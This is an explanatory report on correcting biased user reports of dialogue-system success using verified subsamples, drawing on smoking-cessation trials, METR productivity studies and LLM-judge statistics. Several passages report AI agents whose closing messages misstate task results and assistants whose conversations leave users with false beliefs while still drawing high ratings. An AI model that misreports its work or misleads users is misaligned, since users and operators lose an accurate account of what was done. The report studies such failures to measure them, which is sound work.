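# Measurement-error models that calibrate user reports against verified outcome subsamples

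## What a verified subsample adds to user reports

A measurement-error model describes statistically how recorded values differ from the true values. Statisticians use such models when an accurate measurement is too expensive to take on everyone but a cheaper, less reliable one is available for all. People who run dialogue systems (chatbots, voice assistants, agents that act on websites) often face this problem when they want to know whether the user stopped smoking, whether the hotel has the booking, or whether the answer fixed the fault. Often only the user can tell them, and the user may be forgetful, polite, or misled by the system. They can check what really happened to a small number of users, learn how those users' reports differ from the outcomes, and apply what they learn to everyone else's reports.

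Judging a system by its users' reports is common. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes an evaluation in which paid participants talked to a dialogue system to complete an assigned task, then answered yes or no to whether it had provided all the information. One system scored 0.826 on this "perceived task success" and another scored 0.878, from 86 and 98 usable ratings respectively. These scores measure what participants believed, so they cannot by themselves show whether the second system completed more tasks.

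### Where the method comes from

Epidemiologists met the problem first, with diagnostic tests. As Evans, Guttman and colleagues recount in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, Bross showed in 1954 that the share of people a fallible test labels sick is in general a biased estimate of the share who are sick. In 1970 Tenenbein proposed a solution, which was to apply the cheap, fallible test to the whole sample and an error-free test to part of it as well. Rogan and Gladen published the adjustment now named after them in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Survey researchers do something similar with self-reports. For example, Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, use potassium in 24-hour urine samples to calibrate what people say they eat. Such checks remain uncommon. In *Advice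 on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, Burstyn and Luta (2025) call studies that compare self-reported night work with employment records "rare and sorely needed".

Dialogue systems now need this method because agents act out of the user's sight. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran nine language models on 74 web tasks for users simulated by another language model. The simulated users judged 56% of 800 failed action tasks, such as ordering food or sending an email, to be done. After seeing what had changed on the site, they judged 27% to be done. Some of the misjudgment arose because the agents' closing messages sometimes misstated the result. Simulated users are poor evidence of how often real people misreport, but real users who see only the agent's closing message also have nothing else to base their reports on.

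Developers who use one language model to grade another's answers have the same difficulty, and recent statistical work on these "LLM judges" has revived the older results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the difficulty as a classical measurement-error problem, with a large set of cheap model judgments and a small set that humans have also labelled. The algebra is the same whether a model or a user makes the errors, so much of that work applies directly to user reports.

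### The outcome, the report and the check

Suppose ten thousand people use a quit-smoking assistant, which later asks each of them whether they have quit.

The **true outcome**, Y, is what actually happened to the user. Here Y = 1 if the user is abstinent and Y = 0 if they still smoke. The **report**, F, is what the user says happened, whether by survey answer, rating or thumbs up, and F = 1 means "I quit". The **true rate**, θ, is the share of users who actually succeeded, and the **reported rate**, p, is the share who report success. In the example, θ is 20% and p is 27%, but the assistant's operator knows only p.

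To learn about Y, the operator needs a **reference measure**, a check whose result analysts treat as the truth. The check is a biochemical test for smoking, a log for a booking, and perhaps an expert audit for an answer to a technical question. The choice of check determines what counts as success, and that choice may be debatable. The automatic checker in *PersonaCUABench* marked a task as failed when the agent stopped before the final step, even if the simulated user had asked it to stop there and was therefore right, by their own standard, to call the task done. Such cases account for 138 of the 343 action runs that scored below the same task in its original wording.

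The **verified subsample** is the n users, out of N, who have both a report and a reference measure. In the example, the operator tests a random 400 of the 10,000 users.

Two numbers describe the errors in user reports. **Sensitivity**, Se, is the share of true successes that users report as successes. The **false-positive rate**, f, is the share of true failures that users report as successes. In the example, 95% of abstainers and 10% of smokers say they quit, so Se is 0.95 and f is 0.10. Medical papers usually give specificity instead of f, which is 1 − f, or 90% here. The difference Se − f is **Youden's J**, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 as a summary of diagnostic test performance. In the example, J is 0.85. Perfect reports have J = 1, and reports with J = 0 carry no information because people who failed claim success as often as people who succeeded.

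### How 20% becomes 27%

Everyone who reports success either succeeded or did not. Among the 10,000 users, 2,000 are abstinent and 95% of them, 1,900 people, say they quit. The other 8,000 still smoke and 10% of them, 800 people, say they quit too. That makes 2,700 reported successes, or 27%. In general, by the law of total probability,

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)·f

and with the example's numbers 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27.

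Collecting the terms in θ gives p = f + J·θ, a straight line. The share of users reporting success would be 10% if the assistant helped nobody and 95% if it helped everybody. The reported rate therefore changes less than the true rate. Raising true abstinence from 20% to 30% would raise reported abstinence from 27% to 35.5%, a gain of 8.5 points instead of 10. When J is zero, the reported rate is the same whatever the true rate is, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues note in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

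The bias can go in either direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. The crossing point is f / (f + 1 − Se), which for the smokers is 0.10 / 0.15, or two thirds. Below it, false claims of success outnumber missed successes. Most quit-smoking programmes have true quit rates below two thirds, so with these error rates their reported rates would be too high. At two thirds, the two kinds of error cancel and the reported rate is correct, though some individual reports are still wrong.

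An operator who has only the reports cannot work backwards along this line. The identity has three unknowns (θ, Se and f) and the reports supply one number. All of the following worlds produce the same 27%:

| True rate θ | Sensitivity Se | False-positive rate f | Reported rate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 10% | 27% |
| 27% | 100% | 0% | 27% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 27% |
| 0% | any value | 27% | 27% |

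In the last row, the assistant has never helped anyone. Statisticians call a quantity **identified** if an unlimited sample and the stated assumptions would determine it. Reports alone do not identify θ because, as Evans and colleagues explain, nothing in the sample distinguishes between the combinations that lead to the same reported rate.

### Careless errors, slanted errors and sample size

Some misreporting is random and favors no direction, as when a user misreads the question or taps the wrong button. Other misreporting is systematic and leans one way. Smokers, for example, may claim to have quit because they are embarrassed to admit they haven't. For a quantity such as cigarettes per day, random errors cancel out in the average. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) takes as its standard case an observation equal to the truth plus an error whose mean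 is zero, and the average of many such observations approaches the true average.

A yes-or-no outcome gives no such protection. A smoker can err only by claiming success and an abstainer only by denying it, so if both groups err at the same rate, the larger one produces more of the errors. If 10% of smokers and 10% of abstainers accidentally tap the wrong button, the 8,000 smokers produce 800 false successes, the 2,000 abstainers produce 200 false failures, and the reported rate is 26%. These accidental errors bias the rate nearly as much as the errors in the running example, where smokers misreport at twice the abstainers' rate. Systematic misreporting can also distort comparisons when its size differs between the groups or system versions being compared, which epidemiologists call **differential error**. For example, a friendlier version of the assistant might draw more false claims of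 success and so appear to work better.

More reports do not help with any of this. They shrink the random error from asking some people and not others, which is the only error that an ordinary confidence interval covers. If 100 users answered and 27 reported success, the usual 95% interval would run from about 18% to 36% and would include the true 20%. At the same reported rate, the interval would run from 26.1% to 27.9% with 10,000 users and from 26.9% to 27.1% with a million, making the operator surer of the wrong number. As van Smeden and colleagues explain, a larger sample brings an estimate closer to its expected value given the errors, which need not be any closer to the truth.

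*A general, simple, robust method to account for measurement error* (Kremers, 2021) reports a simulation in which each data set had 4,000 records with an error-prone yes-or-no outcome, and a random 400 of them also had the true outcome. When Kremers fitted a regression to the error-prone outcomes of all 4,000, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 0% to 3.2% of the data sets, depending on the coefficient. Intervals from a method that also used the 400 verified records contained it about 95% of the time. The simulation is a harsh test because its errors were differential, but 4,000 records is not a small sample.

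### What the 400 tests show

If the operator tests a random 400 users, the results should on average look like this:

| | Abstinent (Y = 1) | Still smoking (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports quitting (F = 1)** | 76 | 32 | 108 |
| **Does not report quitting (F = 0)** | 4 | 288 | 292 |
| **Total** | 80 | 320 | 400 |

A real draw would scatter around these expected counts. The number of abstainers, for instance, would usually fall somewhere between 64 and 96.

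The columns give the error rates, which can't be calculated from the reports alone. Sensitivity (Se) is 76 of 80, or 95%, and the false-positive rate (f) is 32 of 320, or 10%. With Se and f known, θ is the only unknown left in the identity, so it is identified.

The table's rows show how many people in each reporting group have actually quit. Of the 108 people who report quitting, 76 (about 70%) have quit and the other 30% have not. That 30% is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate of 10%, which is the percentage of continuing smokers who report quitting. The two rates differ because smokers far outnumber abstainers.

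Of the 400 tested users, 80 are abstinent, so the verified subsample alone gives the right answer of 20%, but with a 95% interval from about 16% to 24%. Reports from the 9,600 untested users can help narrow that interval because J is well above zero, which makes the reports informative. Chen and colleagues note that verified cases alone leave a high variance, while cheap judgments alone leave a bias. Two later sections give the formulas that combine both sources. How much the combination gains depends on J and on the number of tests. Lee and colleagues point out that as the number of unverified cases grows without limit, their contribution to the uncertainty vanishes, and the width of the interval around the corrected rate then depends only on the verified cases. An operator with 10,000 reports and 400 tests would generally do better to buy more tests than to collect more reports.

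All of this depends on choosing the verified subsample at random. Kremers draws the verified records by simple random sampling, and Chen and colleagues assume that selection depends on neither the outcome nor the report. If mainly the successful quitters agreed to take the test, the 400 would include too few smokers and quite possibly give the wrong error rates.

### Verified users from inside or outside the study

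The 400 form an **internal** subsample, drawn from the same users whose reports the operator wants to correct. An **external** subsample comes from another study, whose error rates the operator borrows. *mecor* (2021), a paper on correction software, lists two further designs that draw on the study's own participants. One is the replicates study, which repeats the fallible measurement on the same people. This is a weak substitute for user reports. According to Boe and colleagues, replicates provide sufficient data when the fallible measure is unbiased and its errors are random. Asking twice would expose a user who tapped the wrong button, but a smoker who misreports out of embarrassment is likely to do so both times.

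Boe and colleagues prefer internal data when available, because all the users answered the same question in the same way, the same background information exists for all of them, and what holds in the subsample will probably hold for the rest. With external data, one has to assume that the findings carry over, a property epidemiologists call transportability. This assumption is stronger for some quantities than for others. If the operator borrowed data from a clinic where half of the patients quit, and Se and f were the same as for the assistant, the error rates would transfer. The share of reported successes that are real would not, because it would be about 90% at the clinic and 70% here.

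External data can also include too few people to estimate an important error rate precisely. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. They take the test's error rates from a separate study that included 221 infected people and only 32 uninfected ones. The result depends heavily on one of those 32, whose positive test puts the false-positive rate at 3.1%, enough to account for more than half of the positives in the survey.

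Suppose the assistant's operator skips the 400 tests and borrows a false-positive rate of 5% when the real one is 10%. With Se at 95%, the operator would then estimate from the reported 27% that the true rate is 24.4% instead of 20%, overstating success by more than four points. The same mismatch causes a larger error when J is smaller. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that, for developers who reuse one set of error rates across several models, sensitivity to a mismatch is proportional to 1/J. If only 30% of abstainers reported their success, J would be 0.2, and the same five-point mistake would turn a true 20% into an estimate of 36%.

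The reports allow one check on borrowed rates. Edwards and colleagues note that some combinations of sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed rate, whatever the true rate. For example, if the borrowed f is 30% and Se is 95%, the reported rate must be at least 30%, so an operator who sees 27% can reject that combination. The check does not rule out the mistaken 5%.

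## How far user reports depart from verified outcomes

The error rates in the running example are invented. Measured error rates vary widely with what people report, who asks them, and whether they could observe the outcome. Some of the best measurements come from smoking trials, where researchers have checked people's answers against breath or saliva tests for decades. There is less evidence on AI tools, and it is more recent.

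### The wish to please

Someone who has accepted help to quit smoking may not want to tell the helper that it failed. Hébert, Kendzor and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults*, tested Smart-T, a phone app that sends messages when a user seems likely to smoke. They randomised 454 low-income American adults to Smart-T or to QuitGuide, an app from the US National Cancer Institute. Twenty-six weeks after the planned quit date, 129 participants across the two groups (36.6% of those who answered) said they had not smoked in the past seven days. Only 60 (18.7%) also gave a breath reading low enough in carbon monoxide to confirm it.

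Of the 69 people who reported abstinence but were not verified, some failed the breath test and others have no reading, so they cannot all be counted as misreporting. The percentages imply that about 352 people answered the question but only 321 had a verified outcome. If the other 31 all claimed abstinence and then skipped the test, 38 of the 98 claimants who took it failed (39%), though that split is a guess from the totals. For their main analysis, Hébert and colleagues counted everyone without data as a smoker, which lowers the verified rate to 13.2% of all 454 participants. This rule is common in smoking research and guards against overstating success, but it also treats a missing test like a false claim, so the gap between self-reported and verified rates overstates misreporting.

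A cleaner measure is the failure rate among claimants who took the test. In the COSTED trial, 972 smokers in six British emergency departments received either written information or a package of brief advice, an e-cigarette kit and a referral. Pope, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Cessation of Smoking Trial in the Emergency Department (COSTED)*, report that 186 of them claimed continuous abstinence six months later. Of these, 55 passed a breath test, 31 failed and 100 declined to take it, so the failure rate among those tested was 36%. Across all 186 claims, the test confirmed 30% and contradicted 17%, and the rest remain unverified.

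Three other studies allow the same calculation. Scheuermann, Richter and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of self-reported smoking abstinence in clinical trials of hospital-initiated smoking interventions*, pooled American trials that enrolled smokers during a hospital stay. Berndt, de Vries and colleagues (2016), in *High intensity smoking cessation interventions*, followed Dutch heart patients for a year. *Automated Tobacco Cessation Intervention for Parents in Pediatric Primary Care* covers parents who smoke.

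| Who claimed to have quit | Claims | Tested | Failed | Failure rate among those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients (COSTED) | 186 | 86 | 31 | 36% |
| Hospital patients, US | 1,178 | 822 | 347 | 42% |
| Heart patients, Netherlands | 187 | 87 | 8 | 9% |
| Parents at children's clinics | 158 | 71 | 11 | 15% |

The rate f is a share of all continuing smokers, so it is much lower than these failure rates. In COSTED, 668 people answered the six-month question and 482 of them did not claim abstinence. If the same proportion of untested as tested claimants were smoking, 67 of the 186 claims were false. Adding those 67 people to the 482 gives 549 smokers, so f is about 12%. It would be 6% if all 100 people who declined the test had quit, and 21% if none had.

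The same assumption gives an f of about 4% for the parents, 735 of whom completed the survey. For the American hospital patients it gives about 14%, if the 4,206 survey responses that the KU Cancer Center (2017) reports are the total and everyone else admitted smoking. The 10% in the running example is within the range of these figures.

### Why failure rates run from 9% to 42%

Some of the spread comes from arithmetic. *The validity of self-reported smoking* (Patrick, Cheadle and colleagues, 1994) pooled 51 comparisons between self-reports and biochemical tests. It treats smoking as the positive outcome, so its sensitivity and specificity are reversed relative to the terms used here. On average, 87.5% of smokers admitted smoking (its sensitivity) and 89.2% of non-smokers said they did not smoke (its specificity). In this report's terms, f is therefore 12.5%, the share of smokers who denied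 smoking, and Se is 89.2%.

The remaining 11% of non-smokers are people who said they smoked but tested negative, perhaps because they smoked too little or too long ago for the test to detect. This figure is easy to misquote as the share of claimed quitters who fail a test.

In the running example, where 20% are abstinent, these pooled error rates imply that 36% of the people claiming abstinence are smoking. In a general population where three quarters do not smoke, the same rates imply about 4%. Smokers are equally honest in both cases, but they make up a much larger share of a quit-smoking programme. In an explanation to Medical Xpress (2017), Robert West, the editor of the journal *Addiction*, contrasted very low misreporting in population surveys with the strong pressure that hospital patients and pregnant women would be likely to feel. That pressure is plausible, but a survey would produce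 fewer false claims per hundred even if the pressure were the same.

Pressure also doesn't explain why the heart patients failed least often, since they had strong medical reasons to claim they had quit. The way they were tested probably explains part of it. Most had to return to the hospital for the test, and 100 of the 187 who claimed to have quit never completed it. Patients who were still smoking had more reason to stay away, and Berndt and colleagues think some of the untested reports were probably wrong. They also set a higher threshold for calling someone a smoker than the test's manufacturer proposed, partly because nicotine patches and secondhand smoke can affect the result, and a higher threshold lets some light smokers pass.

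COSTED staff, by contrast, did not tell participants that the breath reading was a check on their answers. They offered £30 for the reading only after participants had completed the questionnaire, so the money could not tempt anyone to claim success. Smokers therefore had less reason to avoid the test, which may be why more of them appeared in the results.

In the American hospital trials, raising the threshold by half lowered the failure rate only from 42% to 39%. How the sample was submitted mattered more, with the odds of passing about three times as high for samples sent by mail as for those given in person. Someone else's saliva is easier to supply by mail, although the people who mailed their samples may also have differed in other ways.

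### When drug levels contradict the reports

Errors can be far larger, as in the VOICE trial, which Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues published in 2015. Researchers gave 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe a daily tablet or vaginal gel, either active or placebo, to test whether the drugs prevented HIV infection. In interviews, the women reported using about 90% of their doses. But when laboratories tested blood from a sample of the women assigned active drugs, they found the drug in 25% to 30% of specimens, depending on the product, although even irregular use would often have left a detectable amount.

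The comparison is rough because the share of doses taken and the share of blood samples containing the drug are different quantities. If we treat them as the share of women who reported using the product (90%) and the share who actually used it (30%), then by the identity from the previous section, f is at least 86% and Youden's J is at most 0.14. Almost all the women reported use, so their reports did little to distinguish users from non-users.

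Adherence estimated from counts of the unused products that the women returned was 86%, close to what the women reported. An analyst who treated those counts as the truth would have wrongly concluded that the reports were accurate.

### Misremembering, and having nothing to compare with

People also misreport when they have nothing to hide. To say whether an assistant saved time, a user has to remember how long the work took and then estimate how long it would have taken without help, which nobody observes.

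*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which the research organisation METR measured the resulting error. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers forecast before the study that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. According to the times they recorded for each task, AI had increased their completion time by 19%.

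That result rests on task durations that the developers reported themselves, although most also recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of the recordings. The contradiction is therefore between two kinds of self-report. The developers noted a duration after each task, which the researchers compared across randomly assigned conditions, and they also made a single overall judgment about a saving that nobody could observe. The design does not separate the error in that judgment due to poor memory from the error due to the missing comparison.

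Because METR studied 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Even the lower end is 22 percentage points away from what the developers believed. In a later post on communicating its results, METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than the slowdown itself. Newer tools have probably changed the slowdown, as METR's later work suggests, but better tools alone do not give users a baseline for comparison.

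The wording of a question also determines which quantity a report can misstate. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value AI let them create, as distinct from how much faster they worked. The two can differ because people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. The technology publisher O'Reilly gives the self-reported gain in value as 1.4 to 2 times. No measured figure accompanies this estimate, so the size of any error is unknown.

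Users of agents may not see even the basic result. In the test by Li and colleagues, more than half of the simulated users' false reports of success disappeared when those users could see what had changed on the site.

### Rating the conversation instead of its result

A thumbs up usually comes during or just after a conversation, before the advice has had time to work or fail. The user can rate whether the answer was clear, friendly or welcome, but an operator may read the rating as evidence that the advice worked.

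Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined user ratings of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used an AI classifier to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these three harms had a higher share of thumbs up than the sample overall.

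When the classifier found signs that harm had already occurred, scores varied with the type of harm. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still scored above the baseline, but those in which users had acted on the assistant's words or judgments against their own values scored well below it. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to whether users were aware of the harm. Users who sent a message that Claude had drafted often came back to say they regretted it, while people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory mostly kept believing it.

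This fits the idea that ratings pick up only the failures users notice, but the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The classifier worked from the same conversations that users rated. It identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users, and harmful actions partly from expressions of regret, which come from dissatisfied ones. Some of the difference in ratings therefore follows from how the classifier assigned the labels. The study also has no ratings of alternative replies to the same users, so it cannot show that the harmful content caused the approval. It does show that users can give a high rating to a conversation that looks bad for them. Nobody checked what happened to these users afterwards, so the data give no Se or f for thumbs as reports of a verified outcome.

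### Who answers

The reported success rate can be wrong even when every report is true. Suppose that nobody in the running example misreports, but half of the 2,000 abstainers answer the survey and only a quarter of the 8,000 smokers do. The operator receives 1,000 reports of success and 2,000 of failure, so the reported success rate is 33%, although the true rate is 20%. Testing the people who answered would not reveal this gap, because their reports are all correct.

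Some people normally fail to respond to follow-up surveys. In COSTED, which paid people £30 for completing the follow-up, 72.5% of the treated group and 65.0% of the control group reported their smoking status at six months. Thumbs ratings are even more selective, since they come only from users who choose to press a button. Sharma and colleagues warn that these users differ from Claude's users in general and that problematic conversations may be over-represented among the conversations they rate. As models improve, fewer people may complain about basic failures, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the ratings even if they had become no more common.

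Selection bias affected METR's attempt to repeat its developer trial. The second experiment, which METR (2026) described in February, collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR called the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

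People who expected the most from AI were thus the most likely to be missing from the experiment, and METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also drove some participants away. The recorded times had become less reliable too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Randomisation had exposed the error in developers' own estimates a year earlier, but it could not correct for the developers and tasks that never entered the experiment.

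### Error rates in a dialogue system

For an outcome that users can observe and have some reason to embellish, such as quitting smoking, the trials above suggest an f of roughly 5% to 15%. It could be higher, because many of the people who said they had quit were not tested. For an outcome hidden from the user, such as whether an agent sent an email, f depends heavily on how honestly the system describes its own work, and the results from simulated users suggest that it can exceed 50%. If training rewards a system for favourable reports, f may also rise over time.

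Sensitivity is harder to estimate. Smoking researchers usually test only the people who claim to have quit, so most trials measure false claims of quitting and assume that nobody who has quit reports still smoking. The 89% sensitivity derived from Patrick and colleagues suggests that this assumption is slightly too generous even for smoking. In a dialogue system, a user whose problem goes away may never return to report it.

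Thumbs ratings depart further from verified outcomes if the operator treats silence as a report of failure. Suppose 5% of users who succeeded and 1% of users who failed press thumbs up. Then sensitivity (Se) is 0.05, the false-positive rate (f) is 0.01, and the difference between them (J) is 0.04. If the true success rate is 20%, only 1.8% of users would report success. Se and f may look far better if the operator counts only users who pressed a button, but they then describe a small, self-selected group.

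An operator who borrows f from one of these trials will get a different estimate depending on the trial. If Se stays at 95%, the quit-smoking assistant's reported rate of 27% gives an estimated true rate of 25% with the f of 4% from the parents' trial, but 16% with the f of 14% from the hospital trials.

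## What to verify, and which users to check

An operator can estimate error rates by checking some of its own users instead of borrowing rates from elsewhere. These estimates depend on how the operator picks the users and on the check, which is also imperfect.

### What a smoking test can detect

Smoking tobacco leaves carbon monoxide in the breath, which a portable meter measures in parts per million (ppm). *Biochemical Verification of Tobacco Use and Abstinence* (Benowitz, Bernert and colleagues) puts the gas's half-life at about four hours, so a regular smoker can test as a non-smoker 6 to 24 hours after the last cigarette. The body also turns nicotine into cotinine, which test strips can detect in saliva. Cotinine lasts longer, with a half-life of 8 to more than 30 hours, and a typical smoker's level takes roughly two to six days to fall below the cut-off.

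These windows are often shorter than the period users report on. *A Culturally Adapted Smoking Cessation App (IndigeQuit)* (Bricker, Santiago-Torres and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which participants report whether they have gone 30 days without smoking, and some of them take a cotinine test. Someone who reports 30 days without smoking but smoked three weeks ago will pass the test.

A short detection window also lets people prepare for a test. In *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in pregnancy*, women received vouchers if they passed a breath test, and the researchers also tested them for cotinine without warning. A woman who stopped smoking for a day before her appointment could pass the breath test but fail the cotinine test.

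Both tests return a number, so researchers have to decide how high a reading counts as smoking. Benowitz and colleagues review a study of 261 smokers who tried to abstain for several days. Counting 5 ppm or more as smoking correctly identified 83% of smoking days and 87% of non-smoking days. With a cut-off of 9 ppm, the figures were 60% and 97%.

Benowitz and colleagues recommend a cut-off between 3 and 6 ppm, depending on the purpose. The low end suits a study that must keep smokers out, while the high end suits a trial of a new treatment, where classifying people who quit as smokers could make a useful treatment look ineffective. The choice of meter also matters, since one brand read 3.8 ppm higher on average than another when the same people used both.

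Cut-offs also change over time. *Mobile health contingency management for smoking cessation among veterans experiencing homelessness* lowered its cut-offs from 6 to 5 ppm for carbon monoxide and from 15 to 6 nanograms per millilitre for cotinine. An operator who similarly tightened a cut-off between two versions of an assistant would probably see f rise, even if users answered just as honestly.

Cotinine tests can misclassify people who use nicotine patches, gum or e-cigarettes as smokers, because these products also deliver nicotine. If a quit-smoking assistant recommends patches, some users who successfully quit would therefore fail the test. Bricker and colleagues will not class people as smokers on cotinine alone if they report abstinence and say they use such products. This rule prevents these false positives, but it relies on another self-report, so a smoker who reports abstinence and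 patch use would go undetected.

In the veterans' trial, such participants had to pass a breath test instead. Researchers could also test urine for anabasine and anatabine, two substances in tobacco that, according to *Anabasine and Anatabine Exposure Attributable to Cigarette Smoking*, distinguish recent tobacco use from nicotine replacement.

### What logs and experts can miss

A log records events on a computer, but the outcome of interest may happen elsewhere. The IndigeQuit app logs how often people open it, on how many days and for how long, but these records don't show whether they smoked. A booking log can show that a hotel's server accepted a request, but not that the dates were right. A support log can show that someone closed a ticket, but the fault may have come back the next day.

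Transcripts are especially easy to misread. For *ATOD*, Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 synthetic dialogues in which a user pursues several goals at once, and labelled the status of each goal at every turn. In one dialogue, a hair appointment is labelled "completed" when the assistant says it is confirmed. That is reasonable for testing how well software tracks goals in a conversation, and they state that they do not measure whether an agent succeeds at its tasks. But an auditor who read only the transcript of a real booking would have no better evidence than the user, and would repeat the user's mistakes.

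Experts can differ in their judgments. One ATOD author reviewed 2,880 decisions made by the language model that scored these dialogues, drawn from 100 dialogues, and judged 94.0% of them acceptable. The rate was 96.8% for decisions about whether one goal depended on another, but only 81.6% for decisions about whether an unprompted suggestion had benefited the user.

That last figure means the author rejected about 35 of 190 decisions. Because nobody else reviewed them, the audit cannot show whether the model was wrong 35 times or whether a second expert would have agreed with the model. The author also saw the model's answer before judging it, which may have raised the agreement. Zhang and colleagues call the audit a preliminary check.

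An operator can learn more about experts' errors by asking two experts to judge some of the same cases separately, without seeing the user's report. If they disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 9%. Having an expert judge some cases again a few weeks later would show how consistent that expert is.

### When the reference is wrong 5% of the time

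An error rate of 5% is realistic even for a laboratory product. The protocol *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in low-income smokers* uses saliva strips with a sensitivity of 93% to 99% and a specificity of 95% to 96% compared with a laboratory method.

Suppose the assistant's operator tests a random 400 users, and the test gives the wrong result for 5% of abstainers and 5% of smokers, whatever they reported. Of the 80 abstainers, 4 fail. Of the 320 smokers, 16 pass. The expected counts are then:

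| | Passes the test | Fails the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports quitting** | 73.8 | 34.2 | 108 |
| **Does not report quitting** | 18.2 | 273.8 | 292 |
| **Total** | 92 | 308 | 400 |

The estimated f is 34.2 / 308, or 11.1%, instead of 10%. This error is small because nearly everyone who fails the test really smokes. The estimated sensitivity falls much more, from 95% to 80%, because most of the 16 smokers who pass had truthfully said that they still smoke, and the operator now counts them as abstainers who deny their success. The estimated true rate rises from 20% to 23%.

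In general, if the reference is wrong with probability e, the operator's estimate of f approaches

[(1 − θ)(1 − e)·f + θ·e·Se] / [(1 − θ)(1 − e) + θ·e]

The second term in the numerator represents successful users whom the reference wrongly marks as failures. Most of them report success, so they look like users making false claims. Their number grows with θ. If a booking agent succeeded for 80% of its users and the error rates were the same, the estimated f would be 25% instead of 10%.

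The formula assumes that the reference test's errors are independent of the report, which may not hold. A smoker who has not had a cigarette since yesterday might both claim to have quit and pass a breath test. If all 16 of the smokers who pass were among the 32 who falsely claim success, the estimated f would be 6.4%. The bias would then be in the opposite direction, making users look more honest than they are.

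### Two protocols for drawing the sample

The IndigeQuit trial is recruiting 776 American Indian and Alaska Native adults who smoke and want to quit. Half receive IndigeQuit and half receive QuitGuide. Everyone reports their smoking after 3, 6 and 12 months, and the researchers mail saliva tests to a random 10% subsample to verify their reports. Participants upload photos of themselves taking the test along with the result, or take it on a video call with staff if they have trouble. This makes it harder to submit someone else's saliva than with ordinary mailed samples.

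If the 10% comes from all participants, it is about 78 people at each follow-up. Bricker and colleagues planned the trial expecting 17.1% of one group and 10.2% of the other to have quit after a year, so only about 11 of the 78 would be abstinent. A subsample of that size can reveal widespread false claims but provides little information about sensitivity.

Schuck, Otten and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of proactive telephone counselling for smoking cessation in parents*, planned a trial with 512 Dutch parents. They would test a random 30% of those who reported seven days of abstinence at the 12-month follow-up. They forecast quit rates of 13% with counselling and 7% without, which imply about 51 such reports and 15 tests. Testing only people who report abstinence reduces the number of tests but leaves sensitivity unmeasured.

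To discourage false claims, Schuck and colleagues also told participants in advance that a random sample of them would have to take a test.

### What happens when people expect a check

People have less reason to lie if they think the truth will come out anyway. Psychologists call this the "bogus pipeline" effect, after a technique that Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described in 1971. An experimenter connects people to an impressive-looking but fake machine, tells them it can read their true attitudes, and asks them to predict its readings. People who believe this tend to admit to less flattering opinions. Smoking researchers adapted the idea by telling teenagers that a saliva sample would reveal whether they smoked, and in some of these studies more teenagers then admitted to smoking.

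When a real test exists, the warning can be truthful. Schuck and colleagues could warn everyone and pay for only a few tests, but because they warned everyone, we can't tell from their study how much the warning helped.

A warning also limits where the resulting error rates apply. *Adjusting Body Mass for Measurement Error with Invalid Validation Data* (Courtemanche, Pinkston and Stewart, 2014) examines this problem in obesity research. Large American telephone surveys ask people what they weigh but cannot weigh them. NHANES, a national health survey, asks the same question in person and then weighs them. Economists had commonly used NHANES to learn how true weight relates to reported weight, then applied that relationship to the telephone surveys.

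The standard correction works only if people misreport their weight in the same way in NHANES and in telephone surveys. But NHANES participants expect to be weighed, unlike telephone respondents. Courtemanche and colleagues tested the assumption with surveys that each represent the whole country. True weights should have the same distribution in all of them, so differences in the corrected weights must come from differences in reporting. They found such differences and concluded that the standard correction was biased. The comparison does not isolate the effect of expecting to be weighed, because people may also answer differently on the telephone than in person.

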